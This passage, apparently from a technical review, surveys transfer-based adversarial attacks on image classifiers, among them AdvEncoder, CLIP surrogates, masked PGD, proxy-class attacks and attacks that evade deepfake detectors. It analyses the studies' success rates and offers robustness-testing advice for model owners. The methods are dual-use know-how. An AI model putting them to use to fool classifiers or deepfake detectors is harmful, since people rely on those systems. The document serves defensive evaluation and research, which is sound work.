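The public pre-trained model an owner starts from is often an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. Its developers often use self-supervised learning, which gets its training signal from the images themselves, for example by training the encoder to produce similar features for two crops of the same picture. The owner then adds a small classifier and trains it on their own labelled images.

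The target computes h(g(x)), where g is the encoder and h is the owner's classifier. An attacker who has downloaded g cannot see h or the owner's images, but can compute the features that h receives. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, attack such targets with AdvEncoder. They train a generator to produce one perturbation that works on many images, so the attacker only has to add it to each new image.

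The attacker cannot tell from the features alone when an image has crossed one of the owner's class boundaries. AdvEncoder therefore pushes the altered image's features away from those of the original and towards those of other images. If S is the cosine similarity, vᵢ the features of image i, v′ᵢ those of its altered version and τ a temperature, the main loss is:

L = log( exp(S(v′ᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(v′ᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ), summing over j ≠ i

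With only one other image and τ set to 1, the loss is 0.8 if the altered version has a similarity of 0.9 to its original and 0.1 to the other image. If these similarities become 0.2 and 0.6, the loss falls to −0.4. Another term rewards changes to fine texture, and a third penalises large perturbations.

Ziqi Zhou and colleagues tested fourteen encoders trained on ImageNet. The table shows the perturbations' average success rate across these encoders, at a budget of 10/255, for two different sets of the attacker's own images.

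| Owner's data | Attacker has CIFAR-10 images | Attacker has ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| STL-10 | 56.7% | 64.3% |
| Traffic signs | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet | 73.6% | 78.8% |

Using ImageNet images raised the averages by five to eight points, but the attack also worked with small photographs unrelated to the owner's task. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) retested AdvEncoder and found that the attacker's choice of images made very little difference. Both results suggest that access to the encoder matters more than which images the attacker uses.

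AdvEncoder can also place a visible patch over 3% of the image. Against ten-class targets, the patch usually succeeded about 90% of the time. A patch that sent every image to the same class would have about the same success rate, since about one image in ten would already belong to that class. The 90% rate may therefore mean that the patch completely overwhelmed the encoder.

The owner can also fine-tune the encoder on their own images, so the attacker's copy no longer matches it exactly. Ziqi Zhou and colleagues report that AdvEncoder still worked well after fine-tuning, in tests with one type of encoder.

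If the surrogate and the target share an encoder, an attacker who has never seen the owner's training images still has most of the target's weights as they were before fine-tuning. A high success rate in this setting is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a target whose owner started from another network or from random weights.

### When the encoder is only a stand-in

If the target was not built on the attacker's encoder, the encoder is a surrogate in the usual sense, and the attack depends on the two networks having similar weaknesses. Ziqi Zhou and colleagues made perturbations with one encoder and tested them on traffic-sign classifiers built on others. They report that the attack transferred between encoders trained by different methods and between encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But all the encoders used the ResNet-18 architecture, so a completely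 unrelated target could be harder to fool.

CLIP, a public vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, gives the attacker another option. The attacker can write a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and use its similarity to the image as the class score:

p(c|x) = exp(S(g(x), t_c)/τ) / Σₖ exp(S(g(x), tₖ)/τ)

Here g(x) is CLIP's features for the image, and t_c is its features for the phrase describing class c. This makes a classifier without any training images, and the attacker can run BIM or PGD on it directly. The attacker needs the class names or plausible guesses, so specialised classes are likely to cause the same trouble as in prompts for a diffusion model.

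The AdvEncoder success rates should not be applied to a CLIP surrogate, because the experiments did not include CLIP and used only encoders trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. If the target's owner fine-tuned CLIP itself, the surrogate and the target share an encoder. Evaluators should report this case separately from targets not built on CLIP, even though the attacker downloads the same file in both.

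### Choosing which attacks to test

An owner testing their own model knows things an attacker has to guess, most importantly which pre-trained network the model started from. This knowledge helps the owner decide which of these attacks to run. The table lists what each attack needs besides the images to be altered.

| Attack | Images needed | Labels needed | When to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype autoencoder | Up to 19 from two of the target's classes | Which of the two classes each image shows | An outsider could collect a few realistic examples |
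| BIA or relativistic generator | Tens of thousands or more, from any varied public source | None beyond those used to train the public classifier | Any target, because the materials are easy to obtain |
| Targeted generator | 50,000 from any source and about 1,300 of the desired class | Which images show the desired class | A particular wrong answer would benefit the attacker |
| AdvEncoder | A public set such as CIFAR-10 | None | The target started from a public encoder |
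| CLIP as a classifier | None | Class names or guesses | Ordinary words describe the target's classes |

If the target started from a public encoder, the owner should test the shared-encoder attack first, because it gives the attacker the greatest advantage. The owner can then repeat the test with an unrelated encoder to see how much the attack's success depends on the shared weights. For a target trained from scratch, BIA is a better starting point, with at least one VGG and one DenseNet as surrogates because their ranking reversed between tasks. The prototype autoencoder is worth adding when the images are so specialised that public classifiers might miss the relevant features.

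How a public classifier was trained can also affect how well its attacks transfer. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial images to resist them. At a budget of 16/255 and without queries, attacks from ordinary surrogates left ordinary targets with an average accuracy of 32.88%, while attacks from adversarially trained surrogates left them with 26.58%. The difference was much larger against adversarially trained targets, which averaged 48.09% under attacks from ordinary surrogates and 13.16% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. An owner who has adversarially trained their model could therefore badly underestimate the risk by testing only ordinary surrogates. Adversarially trained surrogates may not keep this advantage when their training data differ from the target's.

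*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) organises transfer tests by whether surrogate and target share a data source, an architecture and a class balance, which gives eight combinations. A real attacker usually can't tell which combination applies. The target's owner can, and should include the worst case for their model even if an attacker would reach it only by luck. If an attack built on a single mismatched surrogate fails, that is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who makes no queries can prepare many surrogates without the owner noticing.

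## How much success is lost when the data differ

Researchers can measure how much attack success is lost when the training data differ from the target's by comparing surrogates that differ only in their data. The attacks described so far rarely allow this comparison, because their surrogates also differ in architecture, in number of training images or in the attack used. A few studies have varied the data on purpose, but their results do not give a single figure for the loss, partly because each study changed something different.

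### Shared images and shared classes

Richards and colleagues varied how many classes the surrogate and target shared, and how many training images they shared within those classes. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, each model learned 50 of the 100 classes. With 25 shared classes and no shared images, for example, the two models learned those 25 classes from different photographs, and each learned 25 classes that the other did not. Every model received half of the original images, to keep the amount of data constant, and the surrogate always had the target's architecture.

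The attacker made no queries and ran PGD for 1,000 steps with a budget of 0.3 (77/255). This is almost ten times the common 8/255, and perturbations this large are plainly visible on a photograph. The paper does not report how much random noise of the same size would lower the target's accuracy.

Richards and colleagues measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes, averaged over five runs with different random choices of classes and images. The table shows how success correlated with each kind of overlap. Mini-ImageNet consists of smaller versions of images from 100 ImageNet classes.

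| Data | Classes per model | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On Fashion-MNIST and Mini-ImageNet, attack success rose with overlap in both images and classes, as one would expect. However, attacks tended to do worse on CIFAR-10 when the models had more images in common, and on CIFAR-100 when they had more classes in common. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory that explains this.

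The number of images per class may partly explain the pattern. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and Fashion-MNIST has 6,000, so two models can probably learn much the same thing from different halves. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, so it matters more which images a model saw. This could explain a weak correlation on CIFAR-10, but not a negative one. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) proposes that a large enough difference in training data makes two models' gradients less alike, which would generally reduce transfer success.

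A correlation measures how consistently attack success rises and falls with overlap, but not how much success is lost when overlap decreases. A correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a loss of two points or of forty. Success also doesn't always increase with overlap. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack lowered accuracy by 35 points when the models shared half their classes and 75% of the images in those classes, more than in any neighbouring combination, including those with more overlap.

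On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the standard deviation of the results across the five runs also rose as the models shared fewer classes. In a more detailed experiment on a sample of ImageNet, the variance was high whenever the models shared 25 classes or fewer. Part of this increase may come from the test itself. With two shared classes, every test image belongs to one of them, so the result depends heavily on which two were drawn at random, for example cats and dogs or ships and frogs.

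The attacker in this study has one chance and needs a minimum success rate, so the variance between runs matters as much as the average. Suppose two situations both give an average success rate of 40%, but runs range from 38% to 42% in the first and from 15% to 65% in the second. An attacker who needs at least 30% can rely on the attack only in the first situation.

### An attack that does not depend on particular classes

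PGD raises the surrogate's loss in the easiest way, which is often to move the image towards a similar class. If the surrogate has separate classes for huskies and malamutes, PGD may make it classify a husky as a malamute. This is of little use against a target that has no malamute class.

Richards and colleagues designed masked PGD to avoid this problem. Before computing the loss, the attacker multiplies the surrogate's logits by a random list of zeros and ones, called a mask. They repeat the step with T different masks and average the results:

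δ ← (1/T) · Σⱼ Clip{ δ + α · sign(∇_δ J(Mⱼ · f(x + δ), y)) }

Here δ is the perturbation, f gives the surrogate's logits, Mⱼ is the j-th mask, and Clip keeps every value of δ between −ε and ε. The formula follows the paper's description rather than its pseudocode, which adds δ to the surrogate's output instead of to the image, presumably by mistake.

Suppose an image of a husky has logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and −2 for aeroplane. Ordinary PGD raises the loss by lowering the husky logit and raising the malamute logit. The mask (1, 0, 1) fixes the malamute logit at 0 regardless of the pixels, so PGD can only lower the husky logit or raise the aeroplane logit. Averaging over many masks favours changes that lower the true class's logit without relying on raising that of one particular other class.

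The method requires a lot of computation. Richards and colleagues used 250 steps with 100 masks each, which is 25,000 gradient calculations per image, not the 250,000 they report. The masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU hours, compared with about 310 to train the models for one CIFAR-100 experiment.

With masking, success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet hardly depended on the number of shared classes, but it rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. Single runs on the full ImageNet, with 2, 50 and 100 shared classes, showed the same general trend, though without repeats we can't tell how much of it was chance. Richards and colleagues therefore suggest testing only one case, with few shared classes and no shared images, instead of every combination of overlaps, and treating the result as a lower bound on the attack's success.

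The bound is an experimental estimate, not a mathematical guarantee. Both models were trained on images from one dataset, whose creators had collected and labelled everything in the same way. An attacker who gathers their own photographs could have less success than the bound suggests. A lower bound is also of limited use to a classifier's owner, who needs an estimate of the most an attacker could achieve before claiming that the classifier is safe.

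### The same task from two search engines

Alecci and colleagues trained the surrogate and target models on images from different sources. For each of three tasks, telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They removed unsuitable images by hand and kept 10,000 per dataset.

For each task, the researchers trained 24 models, one for every combination of the two data sources, three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) and four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80. Every model served as both a surrogate and a target. Running seven attacks on all the pairs gave 12,096 tests, and six simple alterations, such as blurring or adding noise, brought the total to 12,960.

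The researchers tuned each attack to fool the attacker's own model as often as possible while keeping the altered images' similarity to the originals above 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. With this minimum and a budget of up to 0.3, these attacks could also make visible changes.

Architecture mattered more than the source of the images. Most attacks rarely succeeded when the surrogate and target had different architectures, but they did much better when the architectures matched, even if the surrogate's images came from the other search engine. The strongest attack, TI-FGSM, is designed to transfer and makes perturbations that still work when the image shifts slightly. On the task with men and women, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions.

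The study's design probably made the difference in source look small. Bing and Google return similar pictures for similar searches, and the manual check removed many of the odd ones. The researchers removed duplicates within each dataset but not across the two, so some photographs may appear in both.

The design may have exaggerated the effect of architecture too. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, so two ResNet-18 models probably started from the same pre-trained weights, while a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 could not have. If so, an attacker who matched the target's architecture also had its starting weights, which the AdvEncoder experiments showed to be a large advantage. The tests cannot separate the two effects, so an attacker cannot count on the same benefit from guessing the architecture of a target trained from scratch.

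Comparing the attacks with the simple alterations helps show how much the surrogate contributed. Alecci and colleagues made 336 comparisons per task between a simple alteration and a gradient-based or search-based attack. The simple alteration won 79 times on bikes, 81 on cats and dogs, and 101 on men and women, mostly when the architectures differed. In those cases, the surrogate gave the attacker no advantage over damaging the picture without one.

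The paper's separate analysis of the image source supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. It compares attacks from Bing surrogates on Google targets with attacks from Google surrogates on Bing targets, using the 20/80 class balance. In the task with men and women, attacks on the Google targets were more successful, which fits with those targets' lower accuracy on unaltered images. But the analysis never pairs a surrogate and a target whose images come from the same source, so it cannot show that collecting one's own data lowers success. The paper also reports a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, although it describes that task's curves as nearly overlapping, so the names of the two tasks may have been swapped.

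Attacks succeeded most often on the men-and-women task, where the models were least accurate. Alecci and colleagues infer that inaccurate models are more vulnerable, but their choice of images may explain part of this result. They used only images that "the model" had classified correctly, which must mean the surrogate, because they tested each surrogate's set on all 24 targets. Any ordinary mistake by the target would then count as a successful attack.

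### Unequal class sizes

The 20/80 datasets had 3,500 training images of the larger class and 875 of the smaller. Attacks with TI-FGSM easily made the target mistake an image of the smaller class for the larger, but rarely the reverse. A classifier trained on four times as many images of women as of men is biased towards predicting "woman", so a small perturbation is enough to make it misclassify an image of a man.

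Alecci and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in class balance can severely weaken an attack. Their results suggest that the target's balance matters at least as much, because attacks on the smaller class of a 20/80 target worked with every surrogate, whatever its balance. An overall success rate hides such differences between classes. For example, if an attack succeeds on 95% of the men and 15% of the women, the overall rate on a balanced test set is 55%. Someone evaluating a target with unequal classes, such as a detector of rare defects, should therefore report success separately for each class.

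### Deepfake detectors and a different kind of mismatch

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same scheme to five classifiers that distinguish real faces from manipulated ones. They used a budget of 9/255, much smaller than in the experiments above. One of their three attacks, FPBA, changes both the pixels and the image's frequency content. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

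| Surrogate and attacked images | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same model | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Same dataset, different architecture | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Other dataset, same model | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Other dataset, different architecture | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

In the experiment by Serrano and colleagues, all the surrogates and targets were trained on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. "Other dataset" means only that the images to be altered came from another collection, Celeb-DF. PGD lost about a third of its success on those images, far more than it lost when the architecture differed. This result shows how the attack performs on unfamiliar images, but not how it performs when the attacker lacks the target's training data. The paper nevertheless concludes that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution.

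The 65.1% is puzzling because the attacker crafted those images on the target itself. PGD therefore had the exact gradients and should have succeeded almost every time, wherever the images came from. One possible explanation is that the detectors performed poorly on Celeb-DF even before the attack. Their area under the curve (50 for guessing, 100 for perfect ranking) was 79.8 there, compared with 95.4 on FaceForensics++. If the attack pushed each image away from the detector's prediction instead of its true label, it would have corrected many of the detectors' mistakes. The paper does not say which labels the attack used.

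### Targets trained to resist attacks

Three of these studies tested whether adversarial training still protects a target when the attacker's conditions differ from those in training. Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors with several mixtures of attacks. The table shows the average success of three attacks, PGD, FGSM and FPBA.

| Altered images used in training | Same dataset, same architecture | Same dataset, different architecture | Other dataset, same architecture | Other dataset, different architecture |
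|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three, from all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Every kind of training greatly helped the detectors resist attacks on FaceForensics++, but most kinds made attacks more successful on Celeb-DF, where FGSM training raised the success rate by 10 to 13 points. The retrained detectors were slightly more accurate than the originals on unaltered Celeb-DF images, so a loss of ordinary accuracy does not explain the increase.

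The paper's summary measure reverses the direction of some of these changes. On the other dataset, PGD training raised average attack success by four to five points, but the measure shows a reduction of about 10% because it compares the retrained detector's average over three attacks with the original detector's result for PGD alone. For FPBA training, the measure shows a small increase when success actually fell.

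In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended the search-engine experiments to adversarially trained targets. For each task, they combined the 24 earlier configurations with ten ways of training the target, nine of which involved altered images. This gave 240 targets per task and about 130,000 tests. The surrogates used for the gradient-based attacks had only ordinary training.

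Adversarial training made the target more vulnerable in 20.53% of assessments. Marchiori and colleagues report that these failures were concentrated where surrogate and target differed most. Of all the failures, 32.00% occurred when only the architecture and class balance differed, and 28.70% when the source differed as well. However, each of these two groups contains a quarter of all the model pairs, so a large share of the failures is to be expected. Dividing each group's share of failures by its share of pairs gives a fairer comparison:

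| Condition | Estimated failure rate when it matches | Estimated failure rate when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Image source | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| Class balance | 20.0% | 20.7% |

By this estimate, a different architecture more than doubled the risk that adversarial training would backfire, while a different source or class balance made almost no difference. The one sign that the source mattered in another way is that, for images of men and women, adversarial training reduced the success of the stronger attacks much less when the images came from the other search engine.

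Most of the failures were also small in absolute terms. Nearly three quarters of them involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time against the ordinary model. Marchiori and colleagues measure the change relative to the original rate, so a rise from 4% to 5% counts as a 25% deterioration.

Richards and colleagues hardened both the surrogate and the target with adversarial training. On Mini-ImageNet, the hardened targets were less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 points, and the gap was widest when the models shared few classes. The researchers say in the introduction that adversarial training can raise the attacker's success rate, but by their own measure, the drop in accuracy, success was generally lower. Hardened targets could end up less accurate despite a smaller drop if hardening had reduced their accuracy on unaltered images. For example, an ordinary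 target might fall from 60% to 35%, losing 25 points, while a hardened one falls from 50% to 31%, losing only 19. Because the surrogate was hardened too, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hardening the target, and Awad and colleagues found that hardened surrogates produce stronger attacks.

### Models with no class in common

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, took class mismatch to its limit. Their attacker wants the target to give a particular wrong answer, such as "snake", but the surrogate has no class for snakes. The attack has three steps:

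1. The attacker sends the target some unaltered images from each of the surrogate's classes and records the labels it returns.
2. They look for a surrogate class whose images often receive the desired label. If the target often calls lizards "snake", lizards become the proxy for snakes.
3. They alter the image so that the surrogate sees the proxy class in it, and submit the result to the target.

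The attacker makes the first step's queries only once for the whole campaign, and the target needs to return only labels. The pairings were mostly intuitive and changed little between target architectures, so an attacker could often guess them without any queries.

For the third step, Inkawhich and colleagues compared two methods. An output attack raises the surrogate's final score for the proxy class. A feature attack trains small classifiers on the surrogate's middle layers to recognise the proxy class, then alters the image to raise these classifiers' scores for that class while moving its features away from those of the original. Both attacks used a budget of 16/255 and two surrogates at once.

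The experiments used 30 broad classes made by grouping ImageNet classes, 15 for the surrogates and the other 15 for the targets. The table shows some of the results, averaged over six target architectures. "Any error" is the share of altered images that the target misclassified, and "desired" is the share that received the attacker's chosen label. All the images had been classified correctly before they were altered.

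| Desired class | Proxy class | Output attack, any error | Output attack, desired | Feature attack, any error | Feature attack, desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terriers or retrievers | Spaniels | 27.6% | 13.8% | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicles | Small vehicles | 26.3% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snakes | Lizards | 31.6% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Clothing | Instruments | 24.8% | 8.0% | 42.5% | 8.9% |
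| Large vehicles | Boats | 25.2% | 1.1% | 59.9% | 2.1% |

Targeted success depended heavily on the choice of attack. With small vehicles as the proxy, switching from the output attack to the feature attack raised targeted success from 6.2% to 65.3% with the same data and models. Studies that use only output attacks, including the PGD experiments of Richards and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much protection a class mismatch gives.

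The attack could fail even with a strong pairing. The target often labelled boats as large vehicles, but it almost never gave that label to images altered to resemble boats. Success also depended on the starting image. When the attack used lizards as the proxy for snakes, the target labelled 84% of the altered monkey pictures "snake" but only 32% of the altered clothing pictures.

In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers gave the surrogates all the dog classes and the targets all the cat and vehicle classes. The best targeted result fell to 44.8%, for large vehicles with trains as the proxy. This drop is the study's closest measure of the loss from greater mismatch, but the two versions also use different class pairs.

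Inkawhich and colleagues also used ImageNet surrogates to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Eight of the twenty class pairs they selected matched a class that both datasets contain. The feature attack caused errors on at least 75% of images for every pair. Targeted success ranged from 6.6% to 80.8%. The best result for a class missing from ImageNet was 59.5%, for campsites, with mountain tents as the proxy.

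These rates show that an attacker can achieve a lot with a surrogate trained on none of the target's classes. The study does not measure how much the mismatch reduced success, because it includes no surrogate trained on the target's own classes. Inkawhich and colleagues compare their best results with targeted rates of about 50% from earlier ImageNet work, but the target models in that work had 1,000 classes instead of 15.

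### What each study changed

A study can measure how much success is lost to mismatched training data only if it also tests a surrogate trained on matching data under the same conditions. The last column of the table shows which studies did this.

| Study | What differed | What stayed the same | Perturbation budget | Comparison with matching training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Shares of classes and images in common | Original dataset, architecture, amount of data | 0.3 (77/255) | Yes |
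| Alecci and colleagues | Search engine, architecture, class balance | Task, method of cleaning the images | Up to 0.3, with a similarity limit | Yes, but not in the separate analysis of sources |
| Marchiori and colleagues | The same three conditions, and how the target was trained | Task, ordinary training for surrogates | Tuned under the same similarity limit | Yes |
| Serrano and colleagues | Architecture, source of the attacked images, how the target was trained | Training dataset, class balance | 9/255 | No, since the training data always matched |
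| Inkawhich and colleagues | Classes, architecture and, for Places365, the dataset | Attack settings | 16/255 | No |

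## Why a surrogate trained on other data can still work

Inkawhich and colleagues showed that adversarial examples made with a surrogate can fool a target even when the two models share no classes. Whether an attack transfers depends largely on how closely the models' gradients align.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss as a straight line near the original image. Write g for the target's gradient with respect to the pixels and ĝ for the surrogate's. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε in the direction of ĝ, measured in the ℓ₂ norm, the target's loss rises by about:

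Δloss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The cosine between the gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions. With a budget of 0.5, a gradient norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.2, the loss rises by 0.2, whereas it would rise by 1.0 with the target's own gradient.

A mismatch in the surrogate's training data affects only the cosine between its gradient and the target's. The attacker chooses the budget, the target and the image determine the target's gradient norm, and the length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. A large budget may therefore make up for a low cosine. Suppose the target's answer changes once its loss has risen by 0.2. With a budget of 0.5, the surrogate in the example raises the loss by 0.2, which is just enough. With a budget of 0.3, it raises the loss by only 0.12 and fails, while the target's own gradient would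 still raise it by 0.6. Experiments with very large budgets can therefore hide most of the effect of a data mismatch.

The straight-line approximation holds only for small changes or for models whose loss has little curvature. Demontis and colleagues therefore consider not only gradient size and alignment but also how much the surrogate's loss varies when the surrogate is trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks whose positions depend on the sample, so an attack that climbs one of them may fail even against the same type of model trained on other images. They conclude that attacks from simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates usually transfer better.

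They tested their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, the target was trained on 5,900 images of eights and nines, and the surrogate was trained on 5,900 different ones, without querying the target. All the images came from MNIST, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of training the surrogate on data from another source.

### Fragile features that models share

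In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer a reason why separately trained models have similar gradients. They argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the class well, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but using them makes a classifier more accurate.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change δ:

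useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For example, if y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 with a small change to the input, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally.

The main experiment checks whether non-robust features are enough to train a classifier:

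1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and choose a class for it, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier answers "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
3. Label the image "cat", and train a new classifier on a whole dataset made this way.
4. Test the new classifier on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier was right on 63.3% of test images when the researchers chose the new classes at random, and on 43.7% when they paired each original class with a fixed new one. Ordinary training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The fixed-pair result is more convincing despite its lower accuracy, because the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, whereas a little visible information may have helped in the random version.

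To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-pair images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from the fixed-pair images. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, though five architectures are a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that these features explain every adversarial image. They cite work that constructed perturbations that didn't transfer and from which a new classifier learned nothing useful. This result also fits their account.

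Their argument concerns models trained on independent samples of the same data. We can extend it to an attacker with other data, but the predictions depend on where the images and labels come from:

- *Other photographs.* The surrogate should learn the patterns that separate the classes in both collections. Fine fur texture might distinguish cats from dogs in most sharp photographs, while traces of a particular camera might be useful in only one collection.
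- *Generated images labelled by the target.* The labels reveal how the target responds to patterns in the image, even if the image looks like noise. The relabelled dogs show that labels which look wrong to a person can still teach a classifier something useful.
- *Generated images labelled from their prompts.* Without queries, the surrogate can learn only those fragile patterns that the image generator happens to reproduce.

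Ilyas and colleagues did not test any of these cases. The overlap experiments by Richards and colleagues offer mixed support, since attack success rose with the proportion of shared images on three datasets but fell on CIFAR-10.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, a surrogate trained on different photographs of the same objects should learn more of the features the target uses than we would expect if robust and non-robust features were strictly separate.

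### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Two models can have similar gradients at the original image and very different ones a short distance away. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* therefore explains transfer by both gradient similarity (the cosine between the two models' gradients) and the smoothness of the surrogate.

A model is smooth if the gradient of its loss changes slowly as the pixels change. The researchers measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels; a lower value means a smoother model. Suppose the gradient has length 2. If the eigenvalue is 1, a step of length 0.5 changes the gradient by at most about 0.5, which is modest. If it is 10, the same step can change the gradient by 5, which can make the original direction useless.

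The researchers also derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which increases with gradient similarity. For perfectly accurate models and an attack that always fools the surrogate, the numerator of the bound is 1 − ε · √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest gradient similarity on any image. With ε = 1 and S = 0.141, this is −0.31, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem suggests which properties matter but can't be used to predict a success rate.

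Their main hypothesis about data is that if the target learned from unaltered images, a surrogate trained on unaltered images will usually align with it better than one trained on substantially different data. They tested this by altering the surrogate's training images or labels in four ways, each at five strengths:

- *Cutout* blanks out part of an image.
- *Cutmix* pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels.
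- *Mixup* blends two whole images and their labels.
- *Label smoothing* moves some of the probability from the correct label to the other classes.

They also tried training methods that make the surrogate smoother without altering its data. Input-gradient regularisation penalises large gradients with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularisation does the same for the gradients of the logits. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose training loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

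The table shows attacks on an ordinary VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 surrogates. Success rates are for untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. The ranges cover the strongest and mildest alterations, while the cosines are for a single strength that the paper does not specify.

| Surrogate's training | Gradient cosine | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 53.1% to 71.9% |
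| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8% to 46.8% |
| Cutmix | 0.036 | 15.7% to 37.6% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 27.6% to 49.1% |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 96.6% |

All four alterations lowered the cosine, and most lowered success sharply. Input-gradient regularisation hardly changed the cosine but raised success by 22 points, presumably because it made the surrogate smoother.

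The cosines are small. Even with the same training data, the ordinary surrogate's gradient was nearly perpendicular to the target's, at about 82 degrees. But two random directions among 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. A small but consistently positive cosine is therefore enough for an attack to succeed often, which helps explain why attacks can still transfer when the training data differs considerably.

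The researchers also trained targets on altered images. When both models used Mixup, their cosine was 0.160, compared with 0.038 when an ordinary surrogate, trained on unaltered images, attacked a Mixup target. Alignment therefore depends on whether the surrogate's data matches the target's, and unaltered data is the best guess if the attacker doesn't know what the target learned from. However, the ordinary surrogate fooled the Mixup target more often than the Mixup surrogate did (69.25% vs. 54.43%). Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 models less smooth, which may have cancelled the benefit of better alignment.

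Across all the CIFAR-10 surrogates, attack success correlated with gradient similarity at 0.59 to 0.92 and with smoothness at 0.42 to 0.77, depending on the target and the budget. Larger budgets made smoothness more important and gradient similarity less so. Attack success correlated only weakly with the surrogate's accuracy, at −0.26 to 0.29, partly because the researchers deliberately kept accuracy fairly high, above 90% for the regularised surrogates. Because accuracy varied so little, the experiment provides little evidence about surrogates with very low accuracy.

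Blending photographs or cutting pieces out of them is also different from collecting new ones. The experiments support the general idea that mismatched data weakens alignment, but they do not measure how much alignment an attacker would lose by using another image source or a generator. Pre-training may reduce that loss. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Cutout hardly affected the cosine, and the researchers suggest that the surrogates retained what they had learned from ImageNet before fine-tuning.

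### Moving an image away from its class

In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) focus on the images rather than the models. Classifiers trained on similar data usually agree on typical images and do worse on unusual ones, so they suggest that an untargeted attack transfers well if it makes the image atypical of its class, and a targeted attack if it makes the image typical of the desired class.

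Ordinary PGD lowers p(y|x), the surrogate's probability of class y given the image x. Zhu and colleagues want to lower p(x|y), the probability of such an image among real images of that class. They can't compute this directly, so they fine-tune the surrogate until the gradient of log p(y|x) resembles that of log p(x|y), and then run the attack as usual. In a separate test for unusual inputs, their altered images scored as further from the original data than those from ordinary PGD. They report that the method raised targeted success by up to 40%.

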